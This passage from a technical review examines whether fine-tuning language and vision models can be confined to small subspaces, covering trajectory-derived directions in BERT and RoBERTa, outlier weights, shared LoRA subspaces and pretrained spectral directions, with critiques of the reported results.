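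The checkpoints can also come from different runs. A "model soup" averages the final weights of several models that started from the same pretrained weights and were fine-tuned with different settings. Li, Huang and colleagues combined 72 versions of CLIP, a pretrained image model, fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photographs. The best single version scored 80.38%, an equal average scored 79.97%, and a soup that adds models one at a time, keeping only those that help, scored 81.03%. Learning each model's share of the average raised the score to 81.37%, or 81.67% with separate shares for different groups of layers. The team learned the shares on held-out images because the models already fit their training images closely. *Learning Scalable Model Soup on a Single GPU* describes a version that loads only a few of the models at each step, which cuts memory use more than 13-fold compared with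 an earlier method of learning the shares. Separate runs do not form a training path, so the success of soups is not evidence about the dimension of any path.

Li, Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 2019 language model GPT-2 once on Wikipedia text, saving ten checkpoints over 1,000 steps, and trained the shares on held-out text. The best checkpoint had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) of 20.50, and the mixture lowered this only slightly, to 20.42, or to 20.28 with separate shares for groups of layers. The learning rate was small and fell steadily to the end, so the checkpoints probably contained much less noise to average away than those of image classifiers trained from scratch.

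## Fine-tuning language models inside subspaces taken from their own fine-tuning runs

Zhang and colleagues applied the method, previously used on image classifiers, to pretrained language models. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base normally, extracted 32 directions per layer from the checkpoints, then restarted from the pretrained weights and trained only the coordinates along those directions. Averaged over eight tasks, training in the subspace scored about one point below full fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning happens only in "tiny task-specific subspaces". Their results are good evidence that small subspaces contain good solutions (claim (b)). They did not publish the singular values of the recorded paths, so their results don't show whether the paths were low-dimensional (claim (a)).

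### From a fine-tuning run to 32 directions per layer

BERT-base passes a text through 12 encoder layers. Each layer has four matrices of 768 by 768 for attention, the step in which the words of a text influence one another. It also has two matrices of 768 by 3,072 and some short lists of scales and offsets, which brings it to 7,087,872 weights. The procedure treats each layer separately:

1. Fine-tune the whole model on a task for 32 epochs and save a checkpoint after each epoch. For MNLI, the largest task, train for 64 epochs.
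2. Write the layer's weights at each checkpoint as one long row, and stack the rows into a matrix W with 32 rows and 7,087,872 columns.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition W = USVᵀ and take the 32 columns of V as the layer's directions.
4. Go back to the pretrained weights, write the layer as θ0 + Vz, and train the 32 entries of z.

The embedding layer, which turns word pieces into vectors, and the final classification layer are trained as usual, outside this scheme. The paper's appendix swaps the two run lengths, but the MNLI scores fit the order in the main text.

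Li, Tan and colleagues kept only the leading directions of a partial run, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept every direction of a complete run. The SVD in step 3 therefore only changes the axes of the space that the checkpoints span. The end of the recorded run lies in or near that space, so the objection that the subspace already contains the answer applies here at least as strongly as to image classifiers.

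Working layer by layer saves memory and computation, but it also gives training more freedom. If the whole model had moved along one straight line, this procedure would produce 12 lines, one for each layer, and training could then move each layer by a different amount. With 32 directions in each of its 12 layers, the encoder has 384 directions available. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they found only local subspaces and that nobody has yet established whether one small subspace exists for all the weights together.

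Training a single z gave good but unstable results that depended on its starting values. Zhang and colleagues solved this by training 16 copies with different starting values and using their average:

z = (z⁽¹⁾ + z⁽²⁾ + … + z⁽¹⁶⁾) / 16

They describe this as similar to an ensemble, but it is probably equivalent to training one vector that starts closer to zero. By the chain rule, the gradient for every copy is Vᵀg/16, where g is the gradient for the layer's weights. Because all the copies receive the same gradient at every step, a standard optimiser moves them all by the same amount. Training their average is then the same as training one vector that starts at the average of 16 random starts, which is typically a quarter as far from zero as a single random start. The instability may have come from starting at a random point near the pretrained weights. Starting z at zero, as Li, Farkhoor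 and colleagues did, might have fixed it without any copies.

### Scores on eight tasks

The tasks come from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests from 2018. Besides MRPC, QQP and SST-2, they include CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), STS-B (how similar two sentences are) and three tests of whether one text follows from or answers another (RTE, QNLI and MNLI). Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of training the encoder and averaged each result over five random seeds. They trained the embedding and classification layers normally in all four, so the results with a frozen encoder show how well the model does when only those layers are trained.

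| Encoder | BERT-base, average score | Share of gap closed | RoBERTa-base, average score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 82.13 | 100% | 85.43 | 100% |
| 32 trajectory directions per layer | 81.21 | 93% | 84.40 | 96% |
| 32 random directions per layer | 72.54 | 22% | 71.13 | 50% |
| Frozen | 69.81 | 0% | 57.04 | 0% |

For MNLI, both kinds of subspace had 64 directions per layer. The gap is the difference in score between the frozen encoder and full fine-tuning. It is a fairer measure than the raw score because a frozen BERT already classifies 88.81% of the film reviews in SST-2 correctly, and full fine-tuning adds only three points. The averages are rough summaries because they mix accuracies with correlation coefficients multiplied by 100.

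RoBERTa's percentage is higher partly because it does so badly with a frozen encoder. Its correlation on CoLA is then exactly 0, and its accuracy on MRPC is 68.38%, the score from calling every pair of sentences a paraphrase. Almost any change to the encoder's weights would improve on that, which may be why even random directions close half the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also tried 8 and 16 directions per layer. The results for BERT-base, with the tasks in order of size, were:

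| Task | Training examples | Frozen | 8 directions | 16 directions | 32 directions | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 56.46 | 65.41 | 66.07 | 67.00 | 66.93 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 69.66 | 75.05 | 77.94 | 84.31 | 84.46 |
| STS-B | 5,700 | 78.35 | 87.95 | 89.02 | 89.51 | 89.08 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 27.52 | 54.06 | 57.17 | 60.27 | 59.37 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 88.81 | 89.52 | 90.05 | 89.93 | 91.95 |
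| QNLI | 105,000 | 81.61 | 86.54 | 86.83 | 87.73 | 90.77 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 84.48 | 87.61 | 89.12 | 89.73 | 91.07 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 71.55 | 76.93 | 78.48 | 78.70 | 83.39 |

For BERT, the average rises from 77.9 with 8 directions per layer to 79.3 with 16 and 80.9 with 32. For RoBERTa-base, the averages are 80.1, 82.2 and 84.0. Eight directions per layer close about two thirds of the gap for BERT and four fifths for RoBERTa.

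The results differ between small and large tasks, which the summary score of 81.21 does not show. On the four small tasks, training in 32 directions per layer scores within about a point of full fine-tuning. On the four large tasks, it closes between 36% (SST-2) and 80% (QQP) of the gap, and MNLI needs 64 directions to reach 81.21 and close 82% of the gap. RoBERTa shows the same pattern, but less strongly.

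Zhang and colleagues suggest that complex tasks have higher-dimensional subspaces. One checkpoint per epoch may also be too few for a large task, since an epoch of MNLI has about a hundred times as many steps as an epoch of MRPC.

The least prominent directions can matter a lot. On MRPC, going from 16 to 32 directions raised BERT's accuracy from 77.94% to 84.31% and RoBERTa's from 78.20% to 87.21%, a bigger gain than going from 8 to 16. As with the 30 checkpoints of ResNet8, even a random walk would have only about 3% of its variance in the second half of the directions, so cutting the MRPC subspace at 97% explained variance could have lowered accuracy by six to nine points.

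The scores have no measure of spread across seeds, so small differences mean little. RTE has only 277 validation examples, and BERT's 0.07-point lead over full fine-tuning there amounts to less than one example.

### What the number of free parameters includes

The abstract of the paper mentions "a small number of free parameters" and the introduction gives 32 per layer. For every task except MNLI, the numbers involved in training BERT-base this way are:

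| Item | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Coordinates of the encoder, 12 × 32 | 384 |
| Trained numbers with 16 copies of each coordinate | 6,144 |
| Embedding and classification layers, trained as usual | over 20 million |
| Frozen directions, 12 × 32 × 7,087,872 | 2.7 billion |

The first number is the number of independent directions in which the encoder can move, because the copies add no dimensions, but the whole training problem is larger because the embeddings are also trained. *GOBO* (Hadi Zadeh, Awad and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for compressing such models, reports that BERT-base's embedding tables take up 89 megabytes, or about 23 million numbers. The version that Zhang and colleagues used has a slightly smaller vocabulary. Training these tables with the encoder frozen achieves little, so most of the improvement requires the 384 coordinates. But no experiment froze the embeddings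 while training in the subspace, so it is unclear whether the 384 coordinates would be enough without training the embeddings.

This also rules out a direct comparison with d90. Aghajanyan and colleagues needed 1,861 random dimensions for BERT-base to reach 90% of the full fine-tuning score on MRPC. Zhang and colleagues passed the same threshold, 76.0%, with 16 trajectory directions per layer, or 192 coordinates in total. But the 1,861 dimensions covered the entire model, including the embeddings and the new classification head.

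The frozen directions contain 25 times as many numbers as the model. At four bytes each, these numbers need 10.9 gigabytes, which would nearly fill the 11 gigabytes of memory on the RTX 2080 Ti graphics card that Zhang and colleagues used. The 64 directions for MNLI would need 21.8 gigabytes, so the team must have stored the directions at lower precision or kept some of them off the card.

The method also doesn't save storage after training. Adding Vz to the pretrained weights and discarding V leaves an ordinary fine-tuned encoder with 85 million changed weights. Anyone who receives only the 384 coordinates also needs the 2.7 billion numbers in V to use them. Storage would shrink only if many tasks could share one set of directions, and Zhang and colleagues' transfer tests give some evidence on whether they can.

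The directions come from a run that had already learned the task, so 384 doesn't measure how many directions are needed to find the solution from scratch.

### The first direction is probably the pretrained model itself

Li, Tan and colleagues subtract the average checkpoint before looking for directions, and other studies subtract the starting weights. Zhang and colleagues describe neither step. They note that the columns of V are the principal directions if the columns of W average zero. There is no reason to expect this of a pretrained model's weights. Unless their code subtracts something that the paper doesn't mention, they apply the SVD to the weights themselves.

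Suppose, for example, that a layer has four weights and fine-tuning takes it from (16, 5, 1, 3) through (16, 5, 2, 2) to (16, 5, 3, 1). Only the last two weights change, one rising as the other falls. PCA subtracts the average, (16, 5, 2, 2), and finds one direction, (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71), which accounts for all the variation in the run.

Without the subtraction, the SVD gives two directions:

| | Direction | Share of squared length |
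|---|---|---|
| First | (0.94, 0.29, 0.12, 0.12) | 99.5% |
| Second | (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71) | 0.5% |

The first direction is the average checkpoint scaled to length 1. It dominates because the checkpoints are all far from zero and close to one another. It is unrelated to what changed during training, and the direction of that change is the second one.

Real fine-tuning is likely to give a similar result, because it hardly changes the direction of the weight vector. Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, measured the angle between the weights of BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on the GLUE tasks. For the attention matrices, the angular distance was between 0.001 and 0.027, where 0.5 is a right angle, so the weights turned by at most about five degrees. At that angle, more than 99% of the squared length of the fine-tuned weights lies along the pretrained ones.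 Zhang and colleagues trained for 32 epochs instead of the usual three, so their weights probably moved further, but even at 15 degrees the share would be 93%.

One of the 32 directions in each layer is therefore probably close to the pretrained weights, and the other 31 close to the ordinary principal directions of the path. This lowers accuracy only slightly, since the 31 directions still cover nearly all of the differences between the checkpoints. But raising the coordinate along the first direction multiplies all the weights in the layer by roughly the same factor, so it changes the largest pretrained weights most.

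In the four-weight example, moving one unit along each of the two directions changes the weights by (0.94, 0.29, 0.82, −0.59). The first weight changes the most, although full fine-tuning never changed it.

### Outlier weights

Zhang and colleagues' other main finding is that subspace training changes a few weights in every layer far more than the rest. These changes appear as spikes in Vz, the change that the training makes to each weight in a layer. The spikes were absent when BERT was trained in a random subspace. Zhang and colleagues call the weights outlier dimensions and believe that the weights carry the knowledge needed for the task.

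The researchers tested the importance of outlier weights by setting them to zero and fine-tuning the model in the full parameter space. Zeroing the largest outlier in each layer had almost no effect. They then zeroed all weights whose change was at least three standard deviations from the mean, about 0.3% of the encoder. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen weights.

| BERT-base | SST-2 | MRPC | RTE | MNLI |
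|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.95 | 84.46 | 66.93 | 83.39 |
| Random 0.3% set to zero | 91.79 | 84.46 | 64.48 | 83.68 |
| Outlier 0.3% set to zero | 50.92 | 68.38 | 52.71 | 33.64 |
| Frozen encoder, for comparison | 88.81 | 69.66 | 56.46 | 71.55 |

The scores in the third row are those of a model that ignores its input. On SST-2, 50.92% is the share of positive reviews in the validation set, so a model that calls every review positive gets this score. Likewise, a model that always gives the most common label on RTE scores 52.71%. RoBERTa also scored 50.92% and 52.71% on these two tasks with its own outliers set to zero, and such a match would be unlikely if the two models were using their inputs.

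The collapse probably happens because setting the outlier weights to zero removes their pretrained values as well as their fine-tuning updates. It does not show that the outliers carry what the model learned in fine-tuning. Freezing the encoder cancels all of its updates, and BERT still gets 88.81% on SST-2, so cancelling only 0.3% of them can hardly do more damage.

The outliers may be weights that were already large before fine-tuning. If the first direction in each layer is close to the pretrained weights, moving along it changes the largest pretrained weights the most. The random starting values of z would cause some of this movement even before training begins. A random subspace has no direction that resembles the pretrained weights, so it would not produce these outliers. This explanation is an inference from the description of the method, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

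Several details fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues list the positions of the ten largest outliers in each layer, and 37 of these 120 are scale factors in LayerNorm, an operation that keeps the numbers passing through the network in a stable range. These factors make up only about 0.02% of a layer's weights, but they start pretraining at 1, while most other weights start at around 0.02. Zhang and colleagues also found one outlier that recurs in almost all layers. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that two particular LayerNorm scale factors are consistently among the largest or smallest throughout BERT-base before any fine-tuning.

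Large pretrained weights are also known to matter in BERT. Hadi Zadeh and colleagues found that the weights of each layer closely follow a bell curve, except for fewer than 0.1% that lie far outside it. When they rounded every weight in a layer to one of eight values, BERT-base lost 8.3 points of accuracy on MNLI. Keeping 0.1% of the weights exact cut the drop to less than one point. Setting such weights to zero changes them much more than rounding does.

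The other 83 outliers on the list are evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which the first direction alone produces the spikes. Most of them are in the attention and feed-forward matrices, so they would have to be ordinary weights that are as large as the LayerNorm scale factors. Some may be, but others may be weights that moved unusually far in the recorded run. The spikes are unusually high, but the proportion of outliers is not unusual, because 0.27% of the values in any normal distribution lie at least three standard deviations from the mean.

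In newer models, large weights are not always important. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a handful of weights to zero in OLMo-1B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. Its perplexity rose 3,663-fold, and its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell to 27%, where guessing gives 25%. But in five other models, zeroing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect. Whether the largest 0.3% of weights are vital in BERT-base would therefore have to be checked directly.

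Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning depends on the weights it changes most. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B with LoRA, found the 1,000 weights that had changed most, and trained again with those weights frozen. Accuracy was 62.77%, compared with 62.72% for ordinary LoRA. When they trained only the weights that the pretrained model cannot do without, accuracy fell to chance, while training an equal number of randomly chosen weights in the same matrices improved on the pretrained model.

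Three checks on BERT-base would settle most of this: subtracting the pretrained weights before the SVD to see whether the spikes remain, comparing the outliers with the largest pretrained weights, and resetting the outliers to their pretrained values instead of to zero.

### Decoder-only and larger models

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two small models that label text, and none that generate it. They left out larger models and decoder-only models, the type behind today's chatbots, for lack of computing power. Their full procedure is to record a fine-tuning run, compute an SVD of the flattened checkpoints and train again inside the resulting subspace. Three years later, nobody seems to have repeated it on a decoder-only model, and one likely reason is the memory needed for the directions.

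Anyone who repeats it should subtract the starting weights first. *SPDF* (2023) found that GPT-type models also stay very close to their pretrained weights during fine-tuning, so the first direction would probably have the same problem as in BERT.

The most similar method tested on decoder-only models works inside LoRA, where the columns of the matrix B determine which directions in a layer's output LoRA can affect. In *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) train an ordinary LoRA for a while, then factor B into UC, where the columns of U are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. They then freeze U and train only C and LoRA's other matrix, A. They tested this on two models with 3 billion weights each, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, using six question-answering and maths benchmarks. Replacing B with UC did not change accuracy in any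 of 14 cases.

When training continued from the same checkpoint, the U from the run itself gave better results than any of the alternatives on every benchmark and model compared. On three maths benchmarks, the best results came from keeping only two or four directions in each matrix. A basis frozen after 100 of 400 steps gave poor results, while one frozen after 300 steps did much better. This is further evidence that the directions from early training are not always the ones needed later.

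However, this restriction is much looser than Zhang and colleagues'. A is unrestricted, so the Qwen model still has 682,596 trained parameters, and training continues from the warmed-up model instead of restarting from the pretrained one. The experiments used just two seeds and at most 256 test questions per benchmark, so one question changes a score by about 0.4 points or more.

*FedSubMuon* writes the change to each matrix as UXVᵀ, where U and V have a few columns each and training changes only the small square matrix X. U and V don't come from checkpoints. At intervals, the method adds the current change to the model, resets X to zero and changes U and V. The basic version draws new ones at random, while the FedSubMuon-GT variant rotates the old ones towards the latest gradients. On models with 1 to 8 billion weights, FedSubMuon-GT had the highest accuracy of the compared methods in four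 of five combinations of dataset and model. As with random directions that change at every step, the total movement can cover many more dimensions than any one pair of U and V, so the result does not show that a small fixed subspace is enough.

The strongest evidence from larger models comes from predicting the training path instead of training inside a subspace. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, trained three Qwen models on maths problems by reinforcement learning for 500 steps, saving a checkpoint at every step. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the starting weights from every checkpoint, flattened the differences and applied SVD. Models rebuilt from only the first direction retained nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

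They then took the first direction from only the first 75 or 100 steps of the run, fitted a straight line to the coordinate along it and extended the line to step 500, without further training.

| Model | Before training | After 500 steps | Extrapolated from the early steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% (75 steps) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% (75 steps) |
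| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% (100 steps) |

Two of the statistics that Wei and colleagues offer as evidence of a simple path are weaker than they look, because a random walk would give similar values. In one matrix, the first direction held 81.4% of the variance captured by the top five. The formula for uncentred components gives 84% for a random walk with equal steps. The coordinate along the first direction also rose almost in a straight line, with an R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) above 0.98 in most matrices. In a random walk, it would follow a quarter of a sine wave, which a straight line fits with an R² of 0.96.

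The extrapolated scores are much better evidence. The later steps of a random walk are unrelated to the earlier ones, so extending its early direction would not improve the model. Here, extending the early direction recovered nearly all of the improvement from the remaining 400 or so steps. The path must therefore have had a persistent direction in each matrix that was already visible after 15 to 20% of the run. This supports claim (a) for the part of the path that matters to accuracy. It is also a rare success for claim (c), finding a useful subspace before training is finished.

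The method is sensitive to which early steps are used, though. Extrapolating Qwen3-8B to step 1,000 from the first 50 steps gave 22.7% accuracy, far below the untrained model, while using 125 steps gave 85.6%. For Qwen3-4B, recording more steps made the predictions at step 1,000 worse. Wei and colleagues tested only maths problems, one reinforcement learning algorithm and one family of models. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) applies a similar idea to LoRA checkpoints, but trains a small predictor to continue the path instead of assuming a straight line.

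Wei and colleagues use one coordinate per matrix, or a few hundred for the whole model. Each matrix also needs its own direction, and together the directions are as large as the model. They would be hard to compress if other models resemble the 32-billion-weight code-writing model in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026). That paper takes the difference between two versions of the model's weights and measures how close each matrix of changes is to low rank. The ten largest singular values accounted for only 10 to 19% of the squared change in each layer. As in Xu's small transformers, a path that is simple in the sense of the hypothesis would not necessarily be easy for a small LoRA to reproduce.

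## Whether a subspace found on one task serves another

The method of Zhang and colleagues saves nothing on the task that supplies the directions, because the recorded run has already produced a fine-tuned model. But if the directions from one run also suited the next hundred tasks, one would have to record only that run, and each new task would need a few hundred trained coordinates and almost no storage. The method's practical value therefore depends largely on whether subspaces transfer between tasks.

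Transfer would also help with the generalisation bound of Aghajanyan and colleagues, which holds only if P is chosen without using the training examples. Directions from other tasks meet that condition.

### Directions from other GLUE tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer by extracting directions from a run on one GLUE task and training the coordinates on another. The transferred subspaces generally lost accuracy but still did better than random ones. Subspaces from the four small tasks (CoLA, MRPC, STS-B and RTE) transferred better than those from the four large ones, although the large tasks have up to 150 times as many examples.

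Zhang and colleagues again attribute this to the higher-dimensional subspaces of complex tasks. The wide spacing of the checkpoints may also matter, because those from MNLI may miss the early changes in training, which are perhaps the most useful to other tasks.

Some of the advantage over random subspaces may not come from learning. As in the same-task subspaces, one extracted direction in each layer is probably close to the pretrained weights. Every task's subspace would then contain that direction, unlike a random subspace.

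### One checkpoint from each task

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues stacked one checkpoint from each of the eight tasks and extracted eight directions per layer, which gives the encoder 96 coordinates. For each task, they also built a version that left out that task's own checkpoint and had seven directions per layer.

| Encoder | BERT-base, average score | Share of gap closed | RoBERTa-base, average score | Share of gap closed |
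|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 82.13 | 100% | 85.43 | 100% |
| 8 directions, from all eight tasks | 82.48 | 103% | 85.83 | 101% |
| 7 directions, target task left out | 76.47 | 54% | 75.57 | 65% |
| 8 random directions | 70.82 | 8% | 59.96 | 10% |
| Frozen | 69.81 | 0% | 57.04 | 0% |

The eight-direction subspace does slightly better than full fine-tuning, but this doesn't show transfer, because the subspace includes a checkpoint from the target task's own run. A straight line from the pretrained weights to a finished model contains a good solution, and this subspace comes close to containing such a line for every task. Each direction has one number per encoder weight, so storing all eight takes as much space as storing eight fine-tuned encoders, and the subspace could save storage only if it served more than eight tasks.

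Leaving out the target task simulates that ninth task, because the directions then contain nothing learned from the target task's examples. With the seven directions from the other tasks, BERT scores 76.47, compared with 69.81 for the frozen encoder and 82.13 for full fine-tuning. This closes 54% of the gap, far more than random directions do, and is not much below the 77.9 that BERT reached with eight directions from the target task's own run. RoBERTa scores 75.6 with directions from the other tasks and 80.1 with directions from the target task's own run.

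BERT's average depends heavily on RTE, without which the share of the gap closed falls from 54% to 39%. The borrowed directions close 72% of the gap on SST-2 and 57% on MRPC, but only 32% on MNLI, 26% on QNLI and 25% on CoLA, the only task about grammar. Leaving out RTE hardly changes RoBERTa's figure.

On RTE, BERT scored 75.23 with directions taken from other tasks and 66.93 with full fine-tuning, a difference of about 23 of the 277 validation examples. RTE has only 2,500 training examples, whereas MNLI, which is nearly the same task, has 393,000. QNLI is also related to RTE. A subspace that includes the MNLI checkpoint lets BERT move towards a model trained on far more data than RTE offers.

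Adding RTE's own checkpoint brought the score back down to 67.00. If the other seven checkpoints were the same, the larger subspace contained every solution in the smaller one, so training must have settled on a worse solution. The added direction from RTE's own run probably let training fit the 2,500 examples too closely. RoBERTa did not benefit from borrowed directions in the same way, scoring 67.12 on RTE with them and 76.68 with full fine-tuning.

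### Directions from existing LoRA adapters

Directions can also come from the many LoRA adapters (the trained matrices A and B) that people have already published. In *EigenLoRAx*, Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) collect adapters trained on different tasks for the same pretrained model. For each weight matrix, they stack the columns of all the B matrices, subtract the average and keep the top K principal directions. They do the same for A. To learn a new task, they freeze these directions and train only the coefficients that mix them into a new A and B.

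These directions have far fewer entries than those of Zhang and colleagues. For one layer of BERT-base, each of their directions has 7 million entries because it describes a pattern of change across all the layer's weights. Each direction here has only 768 because it describes a direction in a matrix's input or output. Mixing these smaller directions therefore takes more coefficients. With 12 layers, four sets of directions per layer, 32 directions per set and 8 coefficients per direction, the total is 12,288.

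Kaushik and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa-base with six GLUE tasks, always leaving the target task's adapter out of the extraction.

| Method | Trained numbers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 125 million | 83.84 |
| LoRA | 1.2 million | 83.67 |
| Directions from the other five adapters | 12,000 | 83.65 |
| VeRA | 25,000 | 77.72 |

VeRA, a variant of LoRA that freezes random matrices and trains only scale factors, scored six points lower than the borrowed directions, with twice as many trained parameters. On the same model and six tasks, the leave-one-out subspaces of Zhang and colleagues averaged 73.1 with 84 coordinates in the encoder, against 84.1 for full fine-tuning. The set-ups differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that borrowed directions can be good enough if training adjusts thousands of coefficients.

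Kaushik and colleagues used only one random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. They used that seed for every task's LoRA run. Because LoRA starts A at random, the adapters' A matrices may all have started out identical. They would then overlap even if training changed them in unrelated ways.

Their own test with random directions is hard to interpret. With entirely random directions and 24,000 coefficients, RoBERTa scored 68.38 on MRPC, the score from always answering "paraphrase", and its correlation on STS-B was about zero. Combining random directions with directions from one or two adapters gave equally bad scores, unless the method first made the random directions perpendicular to the others, which raised the scores to 83.09 on MRPC and 85.28 on STS-B. Random vectors with 768 entries are already almost perpendicular, so that step should change little. But the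 same procedure also scales each vector to length 1, and a standard normal vector of that size has a length of about 28. If the failed runs skipped the scaling, they probably failed because their steps were too large.

The quality of the borrowed adapters affects performance. When Kaushik and colleagues added 30% random noise to them, the average score over four tasks fell from 78.8 to 73.3, and the score on MRPC fell by more than ten points.

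They also tested a vision transformer (ViT), an image classifier with 86 million weights. Each task was a subset of the classes in one dataset, and the directions came from the other subsets. On CIFAR-100, training 96 coefficients gave 94.8% accuracy, compared with 90.07% for training only the last layer, 93.79% for LoRA and 97.0% for full training. This closes 68% of the gap between last-layer and full training, but the tasks were all parts of the same dataset.

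A harder test used 490 adapters for Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, each trained on a different instruction-following task. Without further training, Kaushik and colleagues projected finished adapters onto the shared directions and scored the results by their overlap with reference answers. For five tasks whose adapters had contributed to the directions, the average score fell from 58.4 to 54.6. For five new tasks, it fell from 73.1 to 62.5. A good part of each new solution lies in the shared subspace, but a noticeable part lies outside it. Training the coefficients might recover some of the lost performance.

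### Adding tasks one at a time

*Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to tasks that arrive one after another, with no access to earlier data. Its method, Share, starts from one adapter. For each new task, Share trains a few temporary directions, merges them into the shared set with another SVD, and recalculates the coefficients of all earlier tasks so that their adapters change as little as possible.

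On the same six GLUE tasks, Share averaged 78.69 at the end of the sequence, compared with 83.43 for six separate LoRAs. Most of the shortfall comes from MRPC, which scored 68.38 when it was learned and stayed there. MRPC was the second task, so the method had only the directions from CoLA to build on. When Kaushik and colleagues refitted the coefficients at the end, using data from the earlier tasks, MRPC rose to 86.99 and the average to 83.44. The final subspace therefore contained a good solution for MRPC that the early one either lacked or made too hard to find. But every task had contributed to the final subspace, so 83.44 is not a leave-one-out result.

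Their count of 12,000 trained parameters cannot include the temporary directions. Even one temporary direction for the input and one for the output of each matrix would add 1,536 numbers per matrix. Judging from LoRA's 1.2 million parameters, the method probably changes 24 matrices, which brings the minimum addition to about 37,000. Only the coefficients have to be stored for each task, but training needs several times as many numbers.

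### A shared subspace for whole models

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim about shared subspaces in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 Mistral adapters, about 500 ViTs and 50 versions of LLaMA3-8B, and conclude that networks with the same architecture converge to a shared low-dimensional subspace in each layer, whatever their task or starting weights.

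They projected five ViTs that were not used in the extraction onto 16 shared directions, and average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%. They also trained a ViT on five new datasets using 10,000 coefficients instead of 86 million weights. Average accuracy was 91.1%, against 94.5% for full training. The gap was larger on Flowers, a set of flower photographs, where accuracy was 90.1% against 98.8%, or about eight times as many errors. Full training was the only baseline. A frozen ViT with a new last layer can do well on such datasets, so it is unclear how much of these scores comes from the shared directions.

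The fine-tuned LLaMA models would share some directions even if the 50 fine-tuning runs had nothing in common. All 50 started from the same weights, and fine-tuning typically changes weights only slightly. The method subtracts one average per row or column, not the average model, so most of the pretrained matrix remains in the data and the leading directions will be those of that matrix. The first direction of Zhang and colleagues has the same problem. The problem does not affect the adapters, because they contain only changes to the weights.

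Kaushik and colleagues present their theory as motivation, not as a proof of universality. Their theorem gives conditions for estimating a shared subspace from many models, with an error that shrinks as the number of models grows. It does not imply that the subspace is small. They also show that if fine-tuning is linear in the sense of the theory section and every model starts from the same weights, the principal directions of the weight changes correspond exactly to those of the functions the models learned.

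### Directions from the pretrained weights

Directions taken from the pretrained weights would need the least compute to find, because they require no fine-tuning run. An SVD of a weight matrix W gives input and output singular vectors, and the singular values measure how strongly W responds along each. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning keeps to these directions.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, fully fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on 170,000 commonsense questions. The largest singular values of its weight matrices grew, and the leading singular vectors became nearly perpendicular to the original ones, while the other vectors barely moved. Hwang, Cho and Kim (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning with Column Space Projection*, found that full fine-tuning of DeBERTaV3-base, a language model with 184 million weights, largely preserved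 its singular vectors, while LoRA introduced new ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, compared some thirty vision and language models with their fine-tuned versions and found that the leading vectors were the most stable, the opposite of what Si and colleagues found.

Part of the conflict may come from comparing singular vectors by rank. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10 and 9.9, and fine-tuning raises the second to 10.1. Their singular vectors swap ranks, so the first vector before fine-tuning is perpendicular to the first vector after it, though neither vector has changed direction. *CERSA* (Ge, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that fine-tuning preserves the span of the leading vectors rather than each vector, which would allow for such swaps. But swaps should be most common among the smaller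 singular values, which are closely spaced, and Si and colleagues saw the disagreement among the largest.

The size of the update is a more likely explanation. Yu and colleagues found that the leading vectors remained stable mainly when the update was small compared with the pretrained matrix. The top singular values grew in the LLaMA3 run, which suggests a large update.

If fine-tuning barely changes a matrix, its leading singular vectors will barely turn, whichever direction the change takes, so their stability is limited evidence that a subspace serves other tasks. Yu and colleagues swapped the top 30 singular vectors between BERT models fine-tuned on different tasks and found that performance fell little, whereas substituting random vectors clearly hurt it. But the swapped vectors were already nearly the same. Their control with random labels is more informative. The singular vectors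 of a vision model turned much further when it was fine-tuned on shuffled labels than on true ones, so the stability depends on the task, though memorising random labels probably also takes larger updates.

A more direct test is to confine training to these directions. All three teams did something of this kind with DeBERTaV3-base on the eight GLUE tasks:

| Method | What training changes | Trained numbers | Average score |
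|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | 184 million | 88.25 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | A and B | 1.33 million | 88.50 |
| VeRA | scale factors on random matrices | 0.09 million | 87.73 |
| Hwang and colleagues | a map from the top 16 input vectors to the outputs | 0.11 million | 89.69 |
| Si and colleagues | a small LoRA plus 200 scale factors per matrix | 0.33 million | 89.48 |
| Yu and colleagues | a 300-by-300 block in each of four matrices | 0.36 million | 86.73 |

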